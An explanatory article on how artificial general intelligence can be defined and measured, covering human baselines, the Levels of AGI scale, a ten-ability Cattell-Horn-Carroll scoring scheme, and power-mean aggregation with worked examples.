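# Defining artificial general intelligence by capability tests and by efficiency of learning

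## What a definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is general in roughly the way humans are, able to take on many different kinds of problem where most earlier software could handle only one. Companies, forecasters and researchers use the term for different things, and they reach opposite conclusions about the same systems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model, released on 3 September 2026. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a science magazine article on the claim, Musser noted that some older definitions of AGI were met several years ago, while others require faculties that current systems lack. Further testing of Astra cannot settle the dispute until the parties say what they would count as passing.

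### Where the term comes from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). The paper applied it to AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that work with general knowledge, and that could replace a human mind at nearly any point in an industrial or military operation. Such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

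The name "artificial general intelligence" caught on after Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, suggested it around 2001 as the title of a book that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. (Goertzel remembers the year as 2002 or so.) Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that he co-wrote. Goertzel's working title had been "Real AI", but he dropped it because narrow AI is real AI too, he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel gives two reasons against using the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term "strong AI": its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to the builders of a chess machine like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI"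 for a thesis about whether programs have minds.

Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) used their book *Artificial general intelligence* to "christen" a body of work that had no name. Their definition required some self-understanding and autonomous self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system at its creation. It therefore combined breadth, learning and self-direction. Most later definitions keep one of these and play down the others, which explains much of the current disagreement.

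The word "general" originally distinguished AGI from "narrow" AI, programs that each do one thing. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, gives the examples of reading zip codes, detecting card fraud and filtering spam. She argues that the vague word did little harm while every working system was narrow, because everyone understood the direction it pointed in. The vagueness does harm now because AI capabilities are jagged, far above human level in some domains and far below it in others, so AI may meet one definition of AGI years before it meets another.

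Combining narrow programs does not obviously produce a general one. MIRI's *What is AGI?* describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" built from the best narrow algorithms available, which is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. The post acknowledges that this description also fits individual humans fairly well. The human and the kludge differ in how they cope with unfamiliar problems, which no list of their current scores will show.

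### What a system is, what it can do, and what it can learn

Gubrud's wording mixes requirements on a system's inner workings, such as matching the brain's complexity, with requirements on its capabilities, such as being able to run a mine. Requiring understanding or consciousness would also be a condition on inner workings. Under a capability criterion, a system counts as AGI because of what it can do, whatever goes on inside it.

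Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine earlier formulations and argued firmly for defining AGI by capabilities. They point out that scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious, and that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, succeeds without learning as people do. They favor capabilities partly because what a machine does is easier to measure, though they allow that better tools for inspecting networks might one day make inner workings measurable too. Calling a system "AGI" in this sense leaves open whether it thinks or feels.

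Capabilities, however, include both skills and the ability to acquire new ones. A program that plays one board game better than any person alive will always beat a novice who has never seen the game but can learn any game that someone explains. If both are then given the rules of an unfamiliar card game, the novice will play passably after a month, while the program cannot make a legal move. Programs of this kind have existed for years in chess, Go and poker. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests based on the distinction between having skills and acquiring them, notes that researchers had to design and build a new system for each game.

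*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) centres on the distinction between skill and the ability to learn. François Chollet argues that people confuse the two because they go together in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can infer that a strong human player used a general ability to learn it. We can't infer this about a machine whose designers put the skill in. With unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, designers can give a system any level of skill at a task without making it any better at learning.

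A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with known desired results, so anyone can run a system on it and score the output. A learning curve plots performance on a task against the data or compute (the number of arithmetic operations) that the learner has used so far. A benchmark score is the height of that curve at one moment, while learning ability concerns how fast the curve rises on a task that is new to the learner.

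Pretraining is the long first stage in making a language model, in which developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text before giving it a particular job. This complicates the comparison between program and novice. A pretrained model may learn the card game from a page of rules faster than the novice, but it has already read more about games than any person could. Its prior, meaning everything it knows before it meets the task, is huge. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that next-word prediction is a special kind of narrow task, because doing it well requires so much knowledge of the world that the trained model can then attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replied in effect that a truly intelligent system would read far less than people do and learn better from it. The two hardly differ over what the models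 can do, but they disagree about whether the amount of reading should count against them.

### Five choices

Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves several parameters unspecified, and that these largely determine whether a system counts as AGI. Operationalising AGI, that is, replacing the idea with a procedure that two people could carry out with the same result, requires at least five such choices.

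A definition of AGI has to specify which humans to compare the system with. The median adult, a well-educated adult, the specialist in each field and humanity as a whole are very different standards. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so its English prose would be compared with that of fluent writers.

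A definition also has to list the domains it covers, meaning families of related tasks such as arithmetic, driving or legal drafting. The largest dispute is over whether to include physical tasks. The psychologist Gary Marcus once proposed several tests for AGI, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out but require metacognitive ones, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

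The third choice is the level of performance that counts, together with the rule for combining results across domains. Level is independent of breadth, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The combining rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system scores 100 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth, and another scores 80 in all ten. The first leads on average, 91 to 80, but the second leads if systems are ranked by their weakest domain, 80 to 10. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses an adjustable exponent to control how far strong scores can make up for weak ones, and a model's overall score changes with the exponent. If a criterion demands full marks in every domain, the rule affects reports of progress but not whether a system qualifies, because an average reaches 100 only if every score does. Under a criterion that requires only "most" tasks, whether a system qualifies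 can depend on how tasks are counted, so the definition must also specify what counts as one task.

The fourth choice is how much data and compute the system may use in training and while it works. Chollet objects that without a limit, a developer can meet the standard by spending more on them. If the definition sets a limit, the tester also has to find a fair figure for the data and compute humans use.

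Finally, a definition has to specify who turns the goal into a task. A benchmark item comes with a question, an answer format and a way to mark it. Much human work starts from a vague goal such as "make the clinic's waiting times bearable", and a person has to decide which patients count, what the budget is and when to stop. If a human makes these decisions, the test measures only the work that follows. Aguilera Briones does not require AGI to be autonomous, but does require a definition to be explicit about whether it must be, because otherwise a judge cannot know whether performance in response to a human's prompt is enough.

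Four well-known definitions specify these choices to very different degrees. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's more recent mission statement, in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), uses the term but omits the definition. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define AGI as a system "at least as capable as a human at most tasks". *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) restates Chollet's definition as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve novel problems it was not designed or trained for. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to at least match a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency".

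| Definition | Which humans | Which domains | Level and combining rule | Data and compute | Who sets the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blank ("humans") | Economically valuable work | Better than humans at "most" of it; no counting rule | Blank | Partly the system ("highly autonomous") |
| Morris and colleagues | Blank ("a human") | Blank ("tasks") | At least equal at "most"; no counting rule | Blank | Blank |
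| Chollet | Blank | Novel problems, outside design and training | Blank | Data: "efficiently", no figure. Compute: blank | Blank |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Cognitive abilities | At least equal in breadth and depth; no combining rule | Blank | Blank |

The longer texts fill some of the gaps in the short definitions. Morris and colleagues place "Competent AGI" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, and ARC Prize names humans as the standard for learning efficiency. But the longer versions of the OpenAI, DeepMind and Hendrycks definitions set no limit on training data or compute, and apart from OpenAI's two words on autonomy, none of the four short definitions addresses who sets the task.

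### Three families of criteria

A language model might draft contracts, diagnose illnesses and write software as well as specialists do, but only with precise instructions and after training on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. Whether it is AGI depends on which columns of the table one considers important, and the main proposals fall into three families according to the columns they emphasize.

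Under cross-domain parity, a system qualifies if it performs at least as well as a chosen group of humans in all or nearly all domains on a list. The imagined model does well under this kind of definition if the list is right. The OpenAI, DeepMind and Hendrycks definitions are all of this kind. Aguilera Briones separates them because they count different things as the achievement (paid work replaced, a level on a scale, a profile of mental abilities). That finer division is useful for judging who controls a definition, but in each case a tester draws up a list, sets a bar and counts the passes. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) identifies at least eight notions of generality in machine learning. One of its contrasts, between performing many predefined tasks and being trainable for any task, marks the boundary of the cross-domain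 parity family.

A definition can also require equal skill under equal data and compute. The tester gives a human and a machine the same experience and the same compute budget, then compares the skill each reaches. A model trained on a thousand lifetimes of reading would have to be trained on far less. Chollet's measure, which relates skill gained to priors and experience, is similar. The comparison is difficult because the tester has to estimate how much text a childhood is equivalent to and how many operations a brain performs, and decide whether what evolution built into the brain counts as data.

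The remaining family of criteria requires a system to formalise vague goals autonomously, which means turning a loose wish into a problem with stated constraints and a way to tell whether a solution has succeeded. On this view the imagined model has shown nothing yet, because people did the formalising for it. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) comes near such a criterion with its highest level, at which a system receives a goal, "possibly vague and high-level", and develops itself to meet it without human intervention. *ARC Prize 2025* previews a first attempt at a test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that require exploration, planning and working out what the goal is. The designer of each puzzle still fixes its goal in advance, so a scorer can check whether the system found it. A wish for bearable waiting times has no such predetermined answer, and two sensible administrators might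 turn it into two different problems.

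## Which humans set the bar, and on what share of tasks

Under cross-domain parity, whether the same system counts as AGI can depend on which people the tester measures and how many of the listed tasks the tester requires it to pass.

### The candidates

The lowest bar in common use is the median adult's performance on each task. Shane Legg sets roughly this bar. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he uses the term AGI for a machine that can do the mental tasks a typical person can, and perhaps others.

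The median adult is a poor standard for skills that most people never learn. Most of the world's adults do not know the rules of chess, so a program that only makes legal moves would beat the median adult. One fix is to use the median adult after a fixed period of training, such as a month, which in chess would mean a reasonably keen beginner. The machine should then get the same help, such as a briefing on a firm's internal procedures, which a new employee would also need. The length of training must also be chosen, and no single length suits every task, since a month is ample for filing but far too short for surgery.

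Hendrycks and colleagues chose the well-educated adult, which raises the bar mainly in what schools teach. Choosing the skilled worker raises it in each field separately, because the tester compares the system's contracts with those of lawyers and its diagnoses with those of doctors. The best person in each field sets a higher bar. The highest bar is everything that any human can do, including feats that only one person has ever managed.

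Legg has separate names and forecasts for the two ends of this range, which differ only in the humans used for comparison. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while "full AGI" can also produce exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. He discussed both in Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

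No single person meets the standard of a skilled worker or higher in every field. A median lawyer, for example, is not a competent surgeon. Even the median adult is a composite when a test combines several tasks. If scores on ten tasks were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten (one half multiplied by itself ten times). The share is higher in practice because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. But if scores follow a normal curve and every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.5, it is only one in eleven. A system that beats the median adult on every task is therefore more evenly capable than most people.

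### Levels of AGI

The Google DeepMind scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 compares AI systems mainly with skilled workers. They rate a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. A narrow system handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

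| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowdsourced human work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
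| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None; this would be superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues matched several older definitions to their levels. They put Legg's at Competent AGI and OpenAI's, which concerns most economically valuable work, at Exceptional AGI (Level 4, originally called "Virtuoso").

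The comparison group changes from unskilled people at the Emerging level to skilled people at the Competent level, where a system has to match the median. A system at the 49th percentile of doctors is therefore still Emerging at medicine, as is one that barely beats a layperson. Morris and colleagues seem to switch groups when they rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, although their rule requires a comparison with people who can draw.

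"Levels of AGI" is less definite about the share of tasks. A general rating requires the stated performance on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues mention a 90% rule as an example but adopt no figure. They expect the right share to be very high but below 100%, because individual people also perform unevenly across tasks. In the same passage, though, they say that for practical purposes a system has a level if it passes the majority of a benchmark at that level, including new tasks that the testers add. Testers can deny a system the level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. The paper does not propose a benchmark, so its ratings of systems are estimates.

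The placements in the table date from September 2023. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of that time Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and those that required factual accuracy. These ratings illustrate how the scale works, but they are too old to be a guide to current models.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares two newer models with people, but only on two tests. It expresses each model's score as the number of standard deviations above or below the human mean, capped at a limit such as 3 so that one very large strength does not dominate the profile. On the 2025 AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest, the human mean was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, or 1.99 standard deviations above the mean,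 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25, or 2.29 above. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, or 1.02 standard deviations below the mean, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%, or 0.47 above.

Google's models crossed the human average on the puzzles within one generation. The numbers illustrate a method and are not a new placement on the levels. The two reference groups also differ, since the mathematics figures come from people whom the paper treats as experts. Many people do well on the puzzles, so if human scores followed a normal curve, as the paper assumes, even 100% would be only 1.57 standard deviations above the mean, around the 94th percentile. Such a test cannot show that a system is Exceptional.

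### The same scores under different rules

Suppose a tester gives a system ten tasks and works out its percentile on each within three groups: all adults, adults after a month's training in the task, and people who do the task regularly and well. The system passes a task if it reaches the 50th percentile.

| Task | All adults | After a month's training | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | 99 | 96 | 92 |
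| Drafting a contract | 98 | 84 | 46 |
| Diagnosing from case notes | 97 | 88 | 57 |
| Writing a short program | 96 | 81 | 63 |
| Translating a letter | 95 | 86 | 54 |
| Preparing a tax return | 91 | 66 | 41 |
| Summarizing a meeting | 72 | 48 | 38 |
| Planning a conference | 64 | 44 | 29 |
| Teaching a child fractions | 58 | 39 | 22 |
| Learning a new board game by playing it | 31 | 27 | 12 |
| **Tasks passed** | **9** | **6** | **4** |

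If AGI means matching the reference human on most tasks, and "most" means more than half, this system is AGI when the tester compares it with all adults or with briefly trained ones, but not with skilled people. If "most" means at least 90%, it passes only against all adults. If the definition says "all tasks", it fails against every group because of the board game.

The result also depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. Theorem proving is the system's best subject. If the tester lists algebra, geometry, number theory and probability as separate tasks, and the system does equally well in each, it now passes seven of thirteen tasks against skilled people. That is a majority, so the system counts as AGI under the strictest of the three reference groups, though its abilities have not changed. A tester can easily manipulate a "majority" rule in this way. An "all tasks" rule prevents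 this, but a system can then fail because of a single odd task.

### Making a human baseline

The percentiles in such a table come from a human baseline, a set of scores from people who did the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose giving a representative sample of adults the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the system. The tester then reports the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

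Each step in this procedure moves the bar. Burnell and colleagues exclude adults without an upper secondary education, on the grounds that real-world tasks draw on knowledge people usually gain through schooling, which raises the median score on anything taught in school. Practice also raises it, because people lose points on the first few items while they work out what the test requires. People paid a flat fee for each finished task tend to hurry, while a bonus for correct answers encourages them to check their work, so a model will look better beside the flat-fee group. A tight time limit hurts people more than it hurts a model that reads a page in seconds.

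A hypothetical example shows the combined effect these choices can have. A system scores 70 out of 100 on a test, and human scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15.

- Volunteers on a flat fee average 50, which puts the system at the 91st percentile.
- With a bonus for accuracy, the average rises to 60 and the system falls to the 75th percentile.
- With a practice session as well, the average is 66 and the system is at the 61st percentile.
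- Without a time limit, the average is 73 and the system is at the 42nd percentile.

A tester could defend every one of these baselines, and the last puts the system below the median.

Tools make it harder to compare systems with people. If a history quiz is meant to test memory, a system that can search the web is showing its skill at searching, so Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same tools as the system. Sometimes people need tools for the comparison to be realistic. For example, Morris and colleagues say self-driving cars should be compared with drivers who have modern safety aids, since those are the drivers the cars would replace.

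The highest percentiles are also the hardest to measure. In a sample of 1,000 people, about ten are above the 99th percentile, and a larger sample would probably include someone better than the best of them. A claim that a system is "better than all humans" is therefore mostly about people the tester has not measured. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample maximum partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

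A human baseline also has the faults of the tests used to set it. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, review criticism of human intelligence testing, including evidence that teachers' expectations and stereotypes affect some groups' scores more than others'. They conclude that any definition of AGI includes judgments about which abilities are worth having. Choosing which humans to compare a system with is one of those judgments, even when the result is reported as a percentile.

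### Should most people be able to pass?

Some people think a definition of AGI that most humans would fail is a bad definition. Humans are the standard example of general intelligence, they argue, so a test that excludes nearly all of them must be measuring something else. Because some humans have founded branches of physics, "anything a human can do" sets the bar at genius in every field, even though it sounds like an ordinary human standard. Readers then hear that AI is far from "human level" when it is only far from a level that no human has reached. On this view, "AGI" should name the more modest milestone, since "superintelligence" already names the rest.

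One objection to setting the bar at the median adult is that people have cared about AGI mostly because of things that ordinary people cannot do. The median adult does not design new weapons, cure diseases or invent technologies that upend an economy. If a warning about AGI concerns feats like these, using the term for a system that matches the median adult makes the warning look either false or already out of date.

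Both sides have a point, and they want the word for different purposes, but the reply supports less than it seems to. The feats that worry people, such as designing weapons, need rare ability in only one or two fields. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, similarly writes that AI does not have to be general to be dangerous, because superiority in a few strategic domains would be enough. A standard of "everything any human can do" could therefore be met too late to serve as a warning. Someone who wants to know when to worry needs a high bar in the relevant fields and has little use for a count across all fields.

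### Yampolskiy's argument that humans are not AGI

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, rejects human ability as the standard for AGI. He imagines a company that sells a "human-level" AI to a customer, who asks the AI to multiply 317 by 913 and to remember a phone number. The AI fails at both. The company explains that most people would fail too, so the product works as described. The customer would presumably feel cheated, which suggests that "human-level" and "general" mean different things.

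Yampolskiy calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Humans are not general in this sense, because machines can learn some things that no unaided human can. His examples include recovering a password from the sound of typing and predicting a person's age, gender and smoking status from a photograph of the retina. He borrows another example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If a surgeon scrambled the order of the roughly one million nerve fibers that run from each eye to the brain, even in infancy, the person would never learn to see as well as other people do, although the signal would contain the same information. To show that a task is beyond human learning, Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast people learn it and checking whether 120 years would be enough.

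Yampolskiy's conclusion follows from his definition of AGI, but most people will reject that definition. It requires AGI to be at least as capable as every possible learner at every learnable task. Yampolskiy accepts that this makes AGI the same thing as superintelligence, with human-level AI somewhere below, so "AGI" no longer marks a point that a system might reach on the way to superintelligence. His weaker claim, that human abilities are a specialized selection from a much larger space, is easier to defend. LeCun has since co-written a paper with this as its central thesis, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. If it is right, a list of tasks that people find worth testing will always favor people, and a system could have large abilities that the list leaves out.

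### The claim that AGI is already here

In a February 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that by reasonable standards current language models are already AGI. They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They assume that humans have general intelligence, and set aside the opposite view as too remote from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, replying on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, which published *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thought the whole argument depends on this step.

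Chen and colleagues say general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of working or superhuman ability, because no individual would meet all of these requirements. They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarizes. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They argue that the best models have reached the first two tiers and that requiring the third would hold machines to a standard we do not apply to each other.

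Chen and colleagues thus compare the machine with individual people, who have gaps in their abilities. This is fair to the machine in one way, since a brilliant lawyer who cannot do algebra is still generally intelligent. But people mostly have gaps in things that other people also find hard or never learned, while a model can have gaps in things that nearly everyone can do. Under the rule of Morris and colleagues, finding such tasks is one way to show that a system has not reached a level. Whether the *Nature* argument succeeds therefore depends on whether a gap counts for more when most people do not share it, which the comparison with individuals does not settle.

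Other critics objected to the definition. The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, and then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias toward humans. They had argued that a disembodied alien who communicated by radio would clearly be intelligent, as Stephen Hawking was despite his paralysis. Story replied that the alien may be intelligent and still fail their definition, if controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks that humans do. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behavior at all. He argued that a large enough lookup table, listing a good reply to every possible message, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. We credit other people with intelligence partly because we know they are built like us, he argued, and we can reasonably use what we know about how a machine was built as well.

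Maudlin's table is a good objection to the claim that models think, but a much weaker one to a capability criterion, which only concerns what a system can do. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, also complain that Chen and colleagues ignore the underlying process, but one of their examples is a difference that shows up in behavior. In an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources, language models often gave the same final ratings as human evaluators. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, however, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models gave confident verdicts. A score that counted only matching ratings would have missed this. Morris and colleagues include awareness of one's own limits among the metacognitive abilities that an AGI benchmark should test, so on their scale this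 overconfidence would count against a system even if its answers were usually right.

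## Testing a list of mental abilities

Testers who choose the tasks can make a system pass or fail by splitting some tasks and dropping others. Psychologists face the same problem with people, because anyone can invent an intelligence test. They reduced it by using people's test scores to decide which mental abilities to list. Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of AGI on the best-known list of this kind, and Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew up a related one from broader research on human cognition.

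### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Its main tool is factor analysis, a statistical method that looks through many people's scores on many tests for groups of tests on which the same people do well. Suppose 1,000 adults take a vocabulary test, a general-knowledge quiz, a number-series test and a set of pattern puzzles. Those with large vocabularies almost always do well on the quiz, and those good at number series usually do well on the puzzles, but a large vocabulary only slightly raises a person's expected score on the puzzles. The analyst infers two abilities behind the four tests, roughly acquired knowledge and reasoning about new material. The weak link between the two pairs of tests suggests a more general ability that helps on all of them.

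Carroll's 1993 survey of such studies is one of the theory's foundations. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time have moved to designs based on the theory since the late 1990s. Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, co-wrote their paper. Some psychologists criticize the theory, and Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to these critics without answering them.

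### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten headings worth ten points each, with a total of 100 meaning AGI. They split each heading into narrower abilities and described tasks for each, many adapted from tests for people. They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
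| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out the chance that an airline has overbooked a flight | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
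| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number from two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern cannot fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
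| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A system earns most of these points by reaching pass marks. Scoring more than 95% on a set of school arithmetic problems earns the two arithmetic points. For the two science points, a system needs the top grade in two of three subjects on the Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students take for college credit. On Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern, a system earns no points for scoring below the human median, one point for scoring from the median up to the 90th percentile, and two for scoring at the 90th percentile or above. Testers grade its answers once with the puzzles shown as pictures and once with them described in words.

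Both models scored zero on memory storage because neither could carry anything over from one session to the next. The tester gives the system some information, lets it go through 48 hours' worth of other experience, and then asks about the original information in a new session with external tools switched off. The material includes names and faces, a limerick, a short story and an invented cipher. In one task, the system must recall at least 90% of a set of 10 to 20 words, and no more than 10% of the words it gives can be wrong.

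Many well-educated adults would fail that word test too. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every heading, not just someone with a college degree. Full marks in mathematics require multivariable calculus. One point is for producing a short realistic video, which nobody can do unaided. The paper includes image and video generation as a stand-in for human imagination. A full score therefore requires much more than the definition's standard of a well-educated adult.

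The total could also vary with the grader, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept. The framework consists of task descriptions, and anyone may grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Two graders will probably agree about an exam grade, but they may disagree about whether a synthetic voice sounds natural. The voice's naturalness and conversational timing are together worth up to three points.

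These results date from October 2025 and don't show how models such as OpenAI's Astra would score. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The weakness in memory was still a concern in February 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that models were "kind of frozen" once released and named learning from experience as one of the things missing, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026).

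### Combining uneven scores

GPT-5's total of 57 is a plain average of scores that range from full marks in mathematics to zero in memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can hide such unevenness. They write that a system with 90% overall and zero for storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, which is an argument against averaging at all. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

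Fares Fourati, in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the plain average with a family of averages called power means. With scores s₁ to s₁₀ and an exponent p, the power mean is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score.

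GPT-5's ten scores, as percentages, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. For p = 0.5, the square roots of these scores are 9.49, 10, 10, 8.37, 6.32, 0, 6.32, 6.32, 7.75 and 5.48. They average 7.005, and squaring that gives 49. The geometric mean is zero because one of the scores is zero. The table compares these results with those of two hypothetical systems, a version of GPT-5 that scores 30 for memory storage and a system that scores 100 on nine abilities and zero on the other.

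| Exponent p | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30 for storage | Nine full marks and a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 57 | 60 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 57 | 81 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 49 | 0 |

The same modest gain in memory raises the plain average by three points and the geometric mean by 54. The geometric mean also gives GPT-5 the same score as a plainly more capable system that is perfect in nine of the ten abilities and scores zero in the other, because a single zero makes the whole mean zero. The plain average avoids this problem but can hide a missing ability.

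Fourati therefore uses neither alone. His coherence-based measure is the average of M(p) for p from −1 to 1, and it gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. He starts from an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5 and replaces every zero score with a millionth of full marks, because any zero would make the geometric mean zero. The geometric mean he reports for GPT-5, 16%, depends heavily on the size of this substitute. With a hundredth of full marks, it would be about 39%.

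The substitute matters less to the coherence measure, which would be about 22% for GPT-5 with true zeros. But a single true zero makes M(p) zero over the whole negative half of the range, so the system with nine full marks and a zero would score only 36%. Someone who thinks that a general intelligence must have every ability will find this reasonable, but it is much too harsh as a measure of how useful a system is, since many jobs do not require remembering events from days earlier.

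Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of roughly 10% to 18% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence because the share of puzzles a model solves and an average over ten abilities are different quantities, and harder puzzles would have changed how closely the numbers match.

Fourati also applied the measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%. None of the 17 tests whether a model remembers anything after a session ends. The difference between 24% and 67% therefore reflects what is on the list more than how the two models compare, and Fourati says that such a figure means little unless the tests cover all the essential abilities.

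The same question arises for the narrower abilities within each heading. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing comes from full marks for transcribing speech and two points out of three for its voice. It earned nothing for rhythm, musical judgment or telling speech sounds apart, so a geometric mean would also reduce that 60% to zero. The marks for six other headings would fall to zero for the same reason, and only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would keep scores above zero.

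### Whether equal weights make sense

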